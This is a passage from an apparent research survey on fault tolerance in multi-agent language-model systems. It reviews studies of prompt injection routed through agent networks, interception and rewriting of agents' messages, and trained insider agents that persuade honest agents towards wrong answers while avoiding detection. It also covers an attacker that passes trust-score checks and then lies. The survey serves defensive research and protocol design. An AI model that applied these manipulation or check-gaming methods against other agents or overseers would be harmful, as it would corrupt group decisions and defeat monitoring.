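|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 | 0, 0 | 74 | 72 |
| B | 66, 69, 71, 73, 75 | 100, 100 | 71 | 73 |

The two corrupted evaluators make B win, although the honest ones prefer A. Both groups exist before the question arrives, so an attacker can choose these two in advance. Waiting would mainly save effort, since an adaptive attacker could look at the first scores and corrupt the remaining evaluators only if the result is close.

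The designers tested the system against bad workers that inserted advertisements and altered numbers, and against bad evaluators that gave full marks to bad workers and zero to honest ones. They report that the system tolerates both. All of these agents were bad from the start. The designers give no proof for the protocol as a whole.

### Failing to agree without an attacker

All three protocols leave some of the work to ordinary software, such as comparing scores or computing medians. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what happens when the models do nearly all of it. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group must agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent gains from a particular result. In each round, every agent sends a number and a short justification to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when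 two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

In 600 runs without any attacker, only 41.6% succeeded.

| Condition, no attacker | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that malicious agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, no mention of malicious agents | 75.4% |
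| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs timed out, and the group rarely settled on a bad number. With four malicious agents out of twelve, eight votes are needed to stop, so one honest agent that hesitates can keep the game going. The malicious agents could adapt their messages to the conversation, but they were malicious from the start and had to send everyone the same message.

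Both models are small, open and from one family, and a larger model might do better. Without an attacker, a few lines of ordinary code would solve the game every time by having each agent adopt the smallest number it received. With malicious agents, taking the median would still produce agreement, because everyone sees the same list. The game requires the result to be one of the honest numbers, however, and the median would lie within their range but might not match any of them. The low success rates come from asking the models to invent the procedure and carry it out themselves.

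### Do the classical theorems require predictable agents?

Classical fault tolerance is broader than two descriptions of it suggest, if they are taken literally. The 2026 survey of threats to language-model agents argues that it assumes deterministic agents and a known number of faults, and Berdoz and colleagues also associate its guarantees with deterministic algorithms.

The theorems require only an upper limit on the number of faults. A protocol built for t = 3 works with up to three bad parties, and the honest parties never learn how many there were. But the designer has to justify that limit in advance, which is the hard part with prompt injection.

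The theorems also do not require deterministic parties. An honest party must follow its instructions, which in a randomised protocol include tossing a coin. A language model's randomness does not affect the proof as long as the model supplies only the starting value. If the model also counts the votes and decides when to stop, as in the number game, any mistake it makes in doing so is a departure from the protocol, and the agent counts towards t.

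Determinism does matter once the parties act on the decision. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point to state machine replication, the standard method for keeping copies of a database identical. The servers agree on a list of commands and each carries them out itself, so the copies stay identical only if the same command always has the same effect. If ten agents agree on the instruction "settle the invoice" and each interprets it separately, they may record ten different payments. They can avoid this by agreeing on the exact payment and letting software execute it.

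Erratic honest agents also weaken the validity requirement, which applies only when all honest parties start with the same value. Suppose seven agents judge an invoice, one of them is corrupt, and each of the other six is right 80% of the time, independently. All six are right in 26% of cases. In nearly all the others they are split, and the theorem then guarantees that the group will agree, but not that its decision will be right.

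### Honest validators that approve the wrong thing

He and Yu try to fill this gap. In their system, validators judge whether a proposed action is acceptable, for example giving a software account more rights. The system carries out the action once q of the N validators have signed an endorsement. Up to f validators may be Byzantine. The others follow the protocol but can misjudge the action, and He and Yu set separate limits for the two possible errors. At most e honest validators endorse an unacceptable action, and at most u fail to support an acceptable one. These limits hold with a chosen probability, and operators have to estimate them by testing. The threshold q must then satisfy three conditions:

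- q > f + e, so that an unacceptable action cannot collect enough signatures.
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting actions cannot both pass. Their signers would overlap in at least one honest validator, and an honest validator signs only one of them.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that an acceptable action can pass even if the Byzantine validators refuse to sign.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven validators and f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they suppose e = 5 and u = 2. The threshold q would then have to be at least 7 and at most 4, which is impossible. For validators from three model families, they suppose e = 2 and u = 1, and q = 5 is the only solution. They have not yet measured either limit on real models.

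Their first threshold theorems assume a static Byzantine set. In a later discussion of adaptive adversaries, they name targeted prompt injection as a way to influence honest validators during operation. They propose either measuring e on the worst input an attacker could choose or raising f to include the validators the attacker can influence. Raising f can force a small group to add validators. If f rises to 2 in the mixed example, q must be at least 5 and at most 4, so no threshold works. The smallest group that works has nine validators and a threshold of 6, assuming e and u stay the same.

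The second condition of the static result applies unchanged under adaptive corruption, because it compares the overlap with the total number of corruptions, regardless of when they happen. The first condition does depend on timing. Suppose each of seven validators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly endorsing a fraudulent invoice, five signatures release the payment, and an attacker can corrupt one validator.

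| Attacker | What it needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Four of the other six endorse by mistake | 1.7% |
| Adaptive, after seeing all seven votes | Four of all seven endorse by mistake | 3.3% |

The adaptive attacker corrupts a validator that has just rejected the invoice and has it sign an endorsement too, without erasing the rejection. An estimate of e for a fixed group of six honest validators doesn't account for this, because the attacker chooses which six remain honest after seeing which validators made mistakes. Signing software that refuses to sign twice for the same request would remove this advantage, provided the attacker controls the model but not the software.

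An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need to choose which validators to corrupt. Every validator receives the same evidence so that the system can verify that their signatures refer to the same action, and text planted in that evidence reaches all seven at once. He and Yu warn that shared evidence can matter more than having different models. A signed profile also names the committee's members and typically remains valid for 30 days, so a static attacker can identify them and spend that time studying them.

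### Verifiers chosen by a scheduler

Drawing new validators for each task would give an attacker less time to study them. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a different problem, in which a customer pays strangers to run a language model on their computers and wants to be sure that they ran the right one without shortcuts. For each part of the model, a scheduler picks one machine to do the work and several to verify it. The verifiers already have the finished text, so they can repeat the work in a single pass, which the designers estimate takes about 1% of the original computation.

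The scheduler picks machines with a verifiable random function, which takes as input a fingerprint of the request, the number of the model part and the number of available machines. The output determines a shuffled list of the machines, and those at the top get the jobs. The scheduler publishes the output with a proof so anyone can check the selection.

This is public sampling, unlike the secret self-selection in Algorand. The scheduler uses its own key to select all the verifiers, so it knows them as soon as it sees the request. Anyone else can work them out from the published output and the public register of machines. Wang and colleagues describe publication as part of each scheduling round, so it happens before the verifiers start work. They also want machines to be unable to tell verification from ordinary work, but after publication a machine could check whether it had been selected.

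In principle, an attacker who waits for the list can concentrate on a majority of the verifiers, as with any announced committee. Wang and colleagues calculate the chance that a random committee has a dishonest majority, but the calculation treats the bad machines as fixed before the draw. Their defences also work better in one direction than in the other:

- If the verifiers reject the result, the machine that did the work can demand a second, larger committee. An adaptive attacker with corruptions left could go after that one too.
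- If corrupted verifiers accept a false result, this procedure doesn't start. A single honest verifier can still challenge the result with a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that a computation was wrong. But Wang and colleagues themselves describe such proofs as impractical for models of this size.

Delaying publication until the verifiers have committed to their verdicts would keep outsiders from using the list, although the scheduler would still know it.

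Wang and colleagues list adversaries, including one that watches messages and timing and adapts its behaviour, but do not say whether that one can also choose new victims. Their main experiments tested whether differences in a model's internal numbers reveal that it has been compressed. The differences were small when a 7-billion-parameter model ran on two kinds of hardware, and much larger when the model was compressed.

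Prompt injection cannot capture these verifiers, because they recompute numbers and compare them, and they process an instruction planted in the request like any other text. An attacker would have to take over the machines or bribe their owners. But VeriLLM does not protect the model against injection. If the model follows an instruction planted in a supplier's PDF, verification still succeeds, because the machine ran the model correctly.

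### The protocols against each kind of attacker

In the table, "unstated" means that the designers neither prove nor test anything for that attacker.

| Protocol | Roles an outsider can know beforehand | Random faults | Static | Adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | Positions in the network | Tested on ten questions per task | Tested by others; one liar is enough to break it | Unstated | Unstated |
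| Self-Anchored Consensus | Links between agents | Tested | Filter proven; accuracy tested against one attack | Unstated, but the proof about the filter carries over | Unstated |
| DecentLLMs | Workers and evaluators | Tested | Tested | Unstated | Unstated |
| Number game of Berdoz and colleagues | No special roles | Tested; often fails with no bad agents | Tested; one malicious agent sharply reduces success | Unstated | Unstated |
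| Thresholds of He and Yu | The committee, for about 30 days | Covered by the static proof | Proven, if e and u are right | Discussed without a theorem | Unstated |
| VeriLLM | Verifiers, once the scheduler publishes the draw | Covered by the static calculation | Calculated, assuming most machines are honest | Unstated; a public draw helps the attacker | Unstated |

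## Experiments on which agent is compromised

Designers who test how a group of agents copes with a bad member often pick that member at random. *M³Prune* (2025), for example, presents a method for removing unneeded links between agents, and one of its robustness tests makes a randomly chosen agent ignore what the others tell it. Such a test estimates the average damage over all positions. An attacker who can choose will take the position where the attack does the most damage, and if some agents have much more influence than others, that damage may be far above the average. Several studies measure the difference by moving the same attack from one position to another.

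### One stubborn agent among six

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had six language-model agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent was the attacker, instructed to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers tried the attacker in three positions. Two were in a star network, where five agents (the leaves) exchange messages only with the sixth (the hub), and the attacker was either the hub or a leaf. The third was in a complete network, where all agents exchange messages with each other, so every position is equivalent.

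They counted how many honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. Averaged over six models and two sets of questions, an attacker at the hub converted 65% of honest agents, compared with 33% for an attacker in the complete network and 24% for one at a leaf.

To explain the difference, they use a model of opinion formation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed to describe groups of people. In each round, agent i updates its opinion as follows:

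b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [ α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t) ]

- b_i(t) is the agent's opinion after round t, given as a probability for each possible answer.
- s_i is its initial opinion, before it hears from anyone.
- γ_i, its stubbornness, is the weight it gives to that initial opinion in every round.
- α_i is how strongly it holds on to its opinion from the previous round.
- w_ij is the weight it gives to neighbour j. The weights of all its neighbours add up to 1.

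Suppose a question has two possible answers and an honest leaf starts out 90% sure of the right one. Let γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and let the hub be an attacker that gives the right answer a probability of 0. After one round, the leaf's confidence in the right answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.54. After two rounds it is about 0.40, so the leaf now gives the wrong answer, and it eventually settles at 0.30. In a complete network with the same numbers, each honest agent also hears four other honest agents, and its confidence settles at 0.64.

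The agents discuss the question in ordinary language, without calculating any of this, and report a probability for each answer after every round. The researchers then fit the formula to those reports. The fit accounts for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fit the formula only to rounds 0 to 7 and use it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it accounts for 77% to 97%.

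The formula also gives the attacker's share of the final result, which is the weight of its opinion in the average opinion of the whole group, including the attacker. The table uses the same γ and α as the example and assumes that agents weight all their neighbours equally.

| Attacker's position | Share in the model, 6 agents | Share in the model, 60 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
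| Hub of a star | 72% | 67% | 65% |
| Any agent in a complete network | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 29% | 3% | 24% |

The last column measures something different from the other two, so the similar sizes of the numbers mean little. The order of the positions is more informative, because Abedini and colleagues prove that it holds in the model whenever the honest agents are partly stubborn. Adding honest agents weakens an attacker at a leaf or in a complete network, but not one at the hub, because each leaf still hears only the hub. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, groups of eight generally resisted better than groups of four, but the attacker at the hub kept much of its advantage.

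A test that places the attacker at random would miss this. In the six-agent star, the attacker would land on the hub one time in six and on a leaf otherwise, so the measured success rate would be about 31%. That is less than half the rate for an attacker at the hub. It is also slightly below the 33% for the complete network, so the star would appear to be the safer design.

Abedini and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see who talks to whom, and they chose its position in the network themselves. The 65% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who already controls the hub. An outsider would first have to find the hub and corrupt it. A leaf that reads web pages may be much easier to corrupt than a hub that reads only other agents' messages. At these success rates, the leaf is the better target if an injection is more than about 2.7 times as likely to work on it as on the hub.

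The study also tests a defence based on trust scores. The system's owner asks the agents ten questions with known answers, scores each agent, and tells the others how much to trust it. An attacker that answers the ten questions correctly and lies afterwards earns a high score. With one model, GPT-OSS-120B, this attacker succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% for an attacker facing no defence. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions reduced the rate to 15%. Abedini and colleagues call this attacker adaptive because its behaviour adapts, but it would be static in the proofs because it controls the same agent throughout.

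An agent's influence can also depend on where its name appears in a prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested an injection on a team of three robots listed in order. When the injection targeted the first robot, the other two also went wrong in three of five runs. When it targeted the last, the other two went wrong in none of five. This is weak evidence, because if the order made no difference, three such failures in ten runs would all come from attacks on the first robot one time in twelve. Still, the order is easy to change, and an attacker who knows it can use it to choose a target, just as it could use a map of the network.

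### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

Six agents are too few to show how many fewer agents an attacker needs to corrupt when it chooses them well. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same one of two words, such as "tall" and "short". Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Nobody asks the whole population to agree, but it usually does.

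Running a language model for every agent would have been too expensive, so the simulation used recorded policies. Flint and co-workers had earlier described every possible memory to four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and recorded the probability of each model saying each word. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and draws a word with those probabilities. Flint and co-workers had checked that this closely reproduces simulations that query the models directly.

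Passaro and colleagues started with a population that had already settled on one word, then replaced some agents with committed agents, which always say the other word. They searched for the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs. They repeated this for eleven pairs of words, in both directions and with each model's policy. They also varied where the committed agents sat in two kinds of network. In the uneven kind, agents had 8.6 links on average but could have up to 100. In the more even kind, the average was 4.8 and most agents had four or five.

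| Where the committed agents sit | Median share needed, uneven network | Median share needed, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links (hubs) | 3% | 6% |
| Agents chosen at random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

In the uneven network, about 260 well-placed agents had the same effect as 1,600 random ones or 3,500 badly placed ones. A designer who tested random placement would conclude that the population can tolerate about 1,500 committed agents. Under a static adversary, the tolerance is at most about 260. It may be lower, because the agents with the most links are not necessarily the best set for an attacker to corrupt.

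The number of conversations seems to explain most of the difference. Each meeting takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links has over twelve times as many meetings as one with four. By a rough calculation from the distribution of links, the best-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, so an ordinary agent meets one of them in about 16% of its conversations. The share is the same for a random 16% of agents and for the 35% with the fewest links. In the more even network, it is about 13% for all three placements. This explanation fits the medians, but Passaro and colleagues did not test it, and it fits their mean thresholds less well. In the uneven network, the means are 9% for the best-connected agents, 21% for random agents and 37% for the least-connected.

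If the explanation is right, an attacker should look for the agents that message others most often, and a designer should count messages as well as links. In a group of ten agents that are all allowed to write to one another, one may still send half the messages.

The thresholds vary widely with the model and the word. With Llama's policy, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word in six of nine pairs, and two of its conventions collapsed without any attacker. Some conventions gave way only when at least 95% of the agents were committed. Tests on fully connected networks, where every agent can meet every other, can mislead about sparser ones. For Phi-4's favoured words, a randomly chosen minority had to make up 29% of the population in a fully connected network, but only 13% when each agent had four links. Llama's favoured words showed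 the opposite pattern.

The naming game is much simpler than judging an invoice. No word is more correct than another, the agents have no evidence to check, and the committed agents do not try to persuade anyone. The models are also several generations old. The order of the three placements is the more reliable result, since it held in every condition.

### Planning a route to the target

Both experiments begin with an attacker who already controls the chosen agents, but an outsider usually cannot write to the most valuable agent directly. In many systems, one agent browses the web or opens documents, and another can delete files or run commands but takes instructions only from other agents. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tried two published attacks on three multi-agent frameworks. The attacks had worked in 37% to 77% of attempts against single agents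 operating a computer, but neither got the multi-agent systems to carry out a harmful action.

The researchers then designed an attack that plans a route through the system's agents. Their attacker can send requests to the system, read its final answers, and plant text where an exposed agent will find it. It doesn't know the system's structure at first, so it uses the answers to work out which agents exist, what they do, and which agents pass messages to which others. It then chooses an entry point, a target with powerful tools, and a chain of agents between them, and writes the planted text to suit that chain.

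This attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the model, the framework and the shape of the network. Star and tree networks were generally more vulnerable than chains and meshes. In most settings, an attacker who entered at the same kind of agent but spread the text indiscriminately succeeded less than 25% of the time, and less than 10% when the goal was harmful, such as deleting files.

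In that comparison, the attacker without the map also doesn't know the agents' roles and cannot tailor the text to them, so part of the gap may come from better wording rather than a better route. A second comparison tests the route separately. The attacker kept the map but took the shortest path to the target instead of the path that the researchers' model predicted would have the strongest effect. The success rate barely changed in trees, chains and rings, where there is often only one path, but it fell by 12 to 34 percentage points in stars and meshes.

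A planned route can also quickly exceed the number of corruptions a proof allows. In the proofs, an agent that passes on a planted instruction counts as corrupted because it has departed from the protocol. In one of the mesh networks, the chosen path ran through seven agents. The attacker touched only the first, but a theorem that allows two or three corruptions would no longer apply.

Liang and colleagues recovered the networks with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, where 1 means the attacker found every agent and link and invented none. *WebWeaver* (2026), which infers links from the context of messages, scored far lower, with 0.51 for stars and 0.28 for chains on a set of commonsense questions. The two studies used different methods and systems, so they don't show how well an outsider can map a typical network. An attacker who wants only the hub can also use a much less accurate map than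 one who needs the whole chain.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot choose which agent is compromised. One agent from an outside supplier contains a hidden instruction, meant to take effect only when a certain phrase in the user's request reaches it. A coordinating agent splits each request into parts and sends each part to an agent, partly at random. The attacker therefore tries to put the phrase in a part that is likely to reach the compromised agent. An adversary who could steer the seed of a blockchain lottery would gain in the same way.

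Across stars, chains and branching networks, the attack worked in an average of 23% to 33% of runs before the researchers optimised the placement, depending on which of three small open models the agents used. Afterwards it worked in 60% to 65%. The comparison probably overstates what an attacker could gain, because the simulation uses a formula for routing and the optimisation adjusts a quantity that directly raises the chance that the phrase reaches the compromised agent. A real attacker would have to achieve this through the wording of the request, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that real routers may work differently. They counted an attack as successful when a fixed marker appeared in the agent's output, so they did not measure harm.

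### Choosing before the run and choosing during it

In all of these experiments, the victims are fixed before the attacked run starts. Abedini et al. and Passaro et al. choose the positions themselves, and Arif et al. designate one agent as compromised. The attacker in Liang et al. first gathers information through earlier requests, then writes the whole route into the planted text before any agent reads it. As the proofs define the term, these are all static adversaries, some of them very well informed, and a valid static proof covers them.

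The results are therefore evidence against random-fault tests, but not against static proofs. They also suggest an easy way to improve the tests. With one bad agent among six, a designer can try all six positions instead of drawing one at random. With three bad agents among ten, there are 120 possible sets, but many are equivalent. In a star whose nine leaves are alike, there are only two kinds of set, those with the hub and those without. A random draw of three includes the hub only 30% of the time, so the average would again hide most of the damage.

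Measuring what an adaptive attacker adds would take a different experiment, in which the choice of victim depends on the conversation so far. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares early corruptions with late ones, but it chooses the agent and round in advance, regardless of what the agents write. It replaces the agent's response in that round with a biased one, lets the agent respond normally afterwards, and compares the result with a run without the replacement. An adaptive version would choose the agent and round after reading the messages. To show that adaptivity helps, it would have to succeed more often than the best fixed schedule.

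In a star, an attacker who knows the network has little reason to wait before choosing which agent to compromise, because the hub is the most valuable agent in every round. Waiting is more likely to help in the complete network of Abedini and colleagues, where the six positions are identical beforehand and differences can emerge only during the discussion. If the other agents tend to follow whoever argues best, an attacker who waits to find out who that is might convert more than 33% of them. But by then some honest agents may already have settled on their opinions, and the attacker could lose more by starting late than it gains by choosing a better victim.

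## Experiments on attackers who read messages during the run

An attacker who reads the agents' messages during the run can change what it writes or which agent it attacks. Only changing the target goes beyond static corruption. Several research groups have built such attackers, and most of them adapt their wording but keep the same victim.

### Intercepting one agent's messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker has access to the connection into one victim agent, where it reads the messages other agents send and adds instructions of its own, but it controls none of the agents. A language model writes each instruction by comparing the newest messages with its previous instruction, judging whether the discussion is moving towards the attacker's goal, and revising the wording.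 The attacker knows the group's task, but not how the agents connect to one another or which models they use.

The researchers tested groups of three to six GPT-4o agents, built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. On multiple-choice biology questions, the attacker tried to make the group shift its answer four letters along, so that B became F, which matched none of the options. On programming problems, it tried to make the group add a function that scans the user's file names. In a third test, it tried to make the group refuse to answer. These are the success rates for AutoGen.

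| Network | Wrong letter, biology | Extra function, programming | Refusal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree of six agents | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete network of three | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Four agents, random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

In the chain, the victim passes its answer to the last agent without discussion. In the complete network, agents can object, and a letter that matches no option gives them a reason to. An extra function leaves the rest of the program working, so agents have less reason to reject it.

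The attack succeeded more often when the instructions were more persuasive. The researchers wrote three versions of the attacker's prompt, each claiming more expertise, giving more evidence and insisting more firmly than the one before. The success rate for the wrong letter rose from 19.5% to 27.1% to 40.7% in the tree, and from 13.6% to 30.3% to 43.9% in the complete network. The main results do not include an attacker that repeats one fixed instruction regardless of the replies, so they do not show how much of the success comes from reading the messages.

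Agent-in-the-Middle changes messages in transit, which resembles the strongly adaptive adversary's power to replace what a party has sent. However, it changes only what one victim receives, and the victim stays the same throughout. A static adversary who controlled that agent from the start could make it send the same messages, so a valid static proof for one corruption covers the attack.

### Which agent to intercept

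Changing which agent the attacker intercepted sometimes mattered more than improving the wording. In AutoGen's tree, intercepting a parent instead of a child raised the success rate for the wrong letter from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete network, the agents speak in a fixed order and a judge model then reads the whole discussion. Intercepting the third and last speaker instead of the second raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, perhaps because no agent speaks afterwards to object. Two of the paper's tables disagree about which Camel figures belong to the tree and which to the complete network, so the AutoGen figures are safer to rely on.

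He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate software companies. MetaGPT passes work down a line of agents, and the attack succeeded in at least 75% of cases whichever agent it intercepted. In ChatDev, intercepting the chief executive or the chief product officer never worked, because ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase and gives those two agents no opportunity to put code into the product. Intercepting the chief technology officer worked in 45% to 56% of cases, and intercepting the programmer in 60% to 69%. An attacker who chose the agent with the most senior job title would therefore have failed. A tester who picked one of the four agents at random would have measured an average success rate of about 28% on one set of programming problems, less than half the 60% for the programmer.

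All of these positions exist before the run begins, so the best victim is one that a static attacker could choose.

### Choosing a recipient in every round

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that can switch victims while the agents talk. Its framework, MAST, gives the attacker a map of who writes to whom and control over some of the connections. In each round, a planning model reviews the intercepted messages, its overall goal and its earlier steps, then either picks one recipient and a small step towards the goal or does nothing. A second stage rewrites the message to that recipient, within limits on how far its meaning and style may drift from the original.

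An untrained planner succeeded only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers therefore simulated many sequences of steps, had GPT-4o rate the state of the group after each step, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the steps with higher ratings. Training raised the success rate to between 75% and 90%, again depending on the benchmark.

Across six kinds of task and three network shapes, MAST's trained attacker succeeded in 72% to 95% of cases. Agent-in-the-Middle, with its targeted goal, succeeded in 48% to 82% in the same tests. Two design choices favour MAST. First, MAST sets its own goal for each task, and an attack counts as successful if that goal appears in the final output, so a planner can learn to pick goals that are easy to reach. Second, the figures for Agent-in-the-Middle are averages over its three levels of persuasiveness, although He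 and colleagues use the strongest by default.

MAST has the same timing as a strongly adaptive adversary but less control, because it never sees an agent's internal state and has to keep its changes small. It has more freedom in one way, because Yan and colleagues set no limit on how many agents it may mislead. If it rewrites messages to two agents in a group of three, a proof has to treat two parties as corrupted, so no theorem that needs an honest majority applies.

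The experiments do not separately measure how much MAST gains from changing victims. Yan and colleagues remove the training, the filter on training examples and each of the two similarity limits in turn, and they compare MAST with four attacks from earlier papers. They test no version of MAST that must keep one victim for the whole run, so the high success rates could come from the free choice of victim or from skilful rewriting over several rounds.

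Both MAST and Agent-in-the-Middle need connections that don't check where messages come from. Many protocol proofs assume such checks, and ordinary software can provide them by signing every message an agent sends. An attacker on the connection could still block messages, and read them if they were not encrypted, but it could not reword them. Signatures would not help against an attacker who has corrupted the sender.

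### Reports inverted after the decision

Replacing messages can do a lot of damage even when the attacker reads nothing. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents play Stag Hunt, a game about trust. Each agent chooses Stag or Hare. Hare always gives 2. Stag gives 4 if enough agents choose it, and nothing otherwise. The agents speak in turn, and each can read the earlier reports.

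At the start of a run, the simulator picks some agents at random. Whenever one of them makes a choice, the simulator inverts it and has the same model write a justification for the inverted choice. The simulator publishes both before the next agent speaks, and counts the inverted choice towards the outcome. In groups of five where three had to choose Stag, the researchers compared the published choices with the original ones.

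| Inverted agents, out of five | Success counting original choices | Success counting published choices |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Four | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the inversions. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator inverts four of those choices, only one Stag remains. Honest agents became only gradually more cautious as corruption increased. With four inverted agents, honest agents earned an average of 1.44 per turn, less than the guaranteed 2 from choosing Hare. The original choices are not an uncorrupted baseline, because later agents had already read inverted reports when they chose.

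A designer who saw only the 12.3% might wrongly conclude that the agents had stopped cooperating. In the invoice system, the same mistake would be to blame the agents' judgement when somebody is changing their votes on the way to the software that counts them.

The simulator can replace a message, as a strongly adaptive adversary can, but it picks its victims at random and applies a fixed rule, so the experiment belongs with tests of random faults. The inversion sometimes helps the group by turning a Hare into a Stag.

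Suppose four of the five agents choose Stag, one chooses Hare, the group needs three Stags, and nobody reacts to earlier reports. Inverting the choices of two random agents makes the group fail 60% of the time. A static attacker who controls two agents and reports Hare for both also succeeds 60% of the time, because the attacker wastes a corruption when one of them would have chosen Hare anyway. As in the earlier voting calculation, an adaptive attacker who cannot recall messages does no better. An attacker who replaces two choices after seeing all five always succeeds.

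### Insiders that predict the other agents

An insider is a member of the group with a hidden goal. It reads what other members read and can influence them only through its own messages and decisions. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an insider to use what it reads. Three honest GPT-4o agents and the insider start at random points on a line from 0 to 20, and the honest agents have ten rounds to gather at one point. Each honest agent's prompt makes it stubborn, suggestible or neutral.

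The researchers recorded 1,000 games and trained a small neural network to predict where each honest agent would move next. It predicted the exact position 53% to 62% of the time, depending on the type of agent. The insider then practised against this network instead of the real agents, and learned which position to announce in each situation. The accompanying message came from a template, so only the announced position adapted.

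| Fourth member of the group | Groups that gathered | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An extra honest agent | 95% | 4.32 |
| An insider with malicious instructions and no training | 86% | 4.56 |
| A trained insider that knows each agent's type | 83% | 4.91 |
| A trained insider that infers each agent's type | 84% | 4.85 |

Training the insider added little. The trained insider beat the untrained one in only five of the ten mixtures of agent types. Each row covers 500 games, so a gap of two or three points between the insiders could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues call the results preliminary.

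Largely the same group, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), later built a stronger insider in *Persuasion from Within* by training a language model to imitate the honest agents' complete replies, including their arguments. They tested the insider in the gathering game and in three-round debates about difficult multiple-choice questions, with three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. In the debates, the insider argues for an assigned wrong answer. Before each message, it drafts eight arguments, uses the trained model to predict how the honest agents would respond to each, and sends the most promising one.

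The insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 42.8%. In the gathering game, the share of successful groups fell from 45.8% to 14.0%. A separate language model that read the finished debates identified the insider in 13% of them, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack.

Training the insider before the debate contributed far more than having it plan during the debate. A trained insider without the eight drafts still reduced accuracy to 31.9%, while an untrained insider with the drafts reduced it only to 55.2%. The untrained insider can also read the debate and respond to it, so reading alone achieves little.

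An outsider who can only plant text in a document would struggle to repeat this preparation, which took about 3,000 recorded debates and almost as many live ones. The honest group was also an easy target, because one of the three agents had instructions that described it as extremely suggestible and told it to prefer other agents' answers. Winning over that agent and one neutral agent gave the insider a majority.

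In the proofs, this insider counts as one statically corrupted party. It does damage because honest agents may abandon correct answers after reading a persuasive argument. If the agents cast sealed votes before the discussion and software counted them, the insider could change only its own vote.

### Defences against the trained insider

Ju and colleagues also tested adapted versions of two protocols discussed earlier, CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus. In their version of CP-WBFT, software reads an agent's confidence from the model's word probabilities, so an insider cannot simply claim to be certain. They also tested W-MSR, a filter that makes each agent ignore the dissenting neighbour whose answer has the least support. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy in the debates.

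| Defence | No attack | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT, adapted | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, adapted | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Training the honest agents on recorded attacks | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The result for Self-Anchored Consensus fills a gap in the protocol's own tests, where the liars relied mainly on false confidence scores. Grading each answer helped only a little against an insider that argues well. Training the honest agents on recorded attacks worked much better and also protected them against the strongest earlier attack. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against any of the defences. In *PIPETTE*, new attacks got through defences trained on older ones, which suggests that the 68.8% figure is optimistic.

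### Working out who is who

An attacker has to recognise a good victim to choose one during a run. The insider in Sun and colleagues' experiment identified the honest agents' types correctly every time after watching one game. The test was easy because the prompts exaggerate the three types and tell the agents to sound like them.

Ju and colleagues trained one imitation model that knew each agent's type and another that had to infer it from the agent's behaviour. In the gathering game, the second model predicted the first move correctly 29% of the time, against 59% for the first model. The gap fell to about three percentage points from the second round and about one from the fourth. An observer can therefore learn how an agent reacts in two or three rounds, which is early enough to act on it in a ten-round discussion but perhaps too late in a three-round debate.

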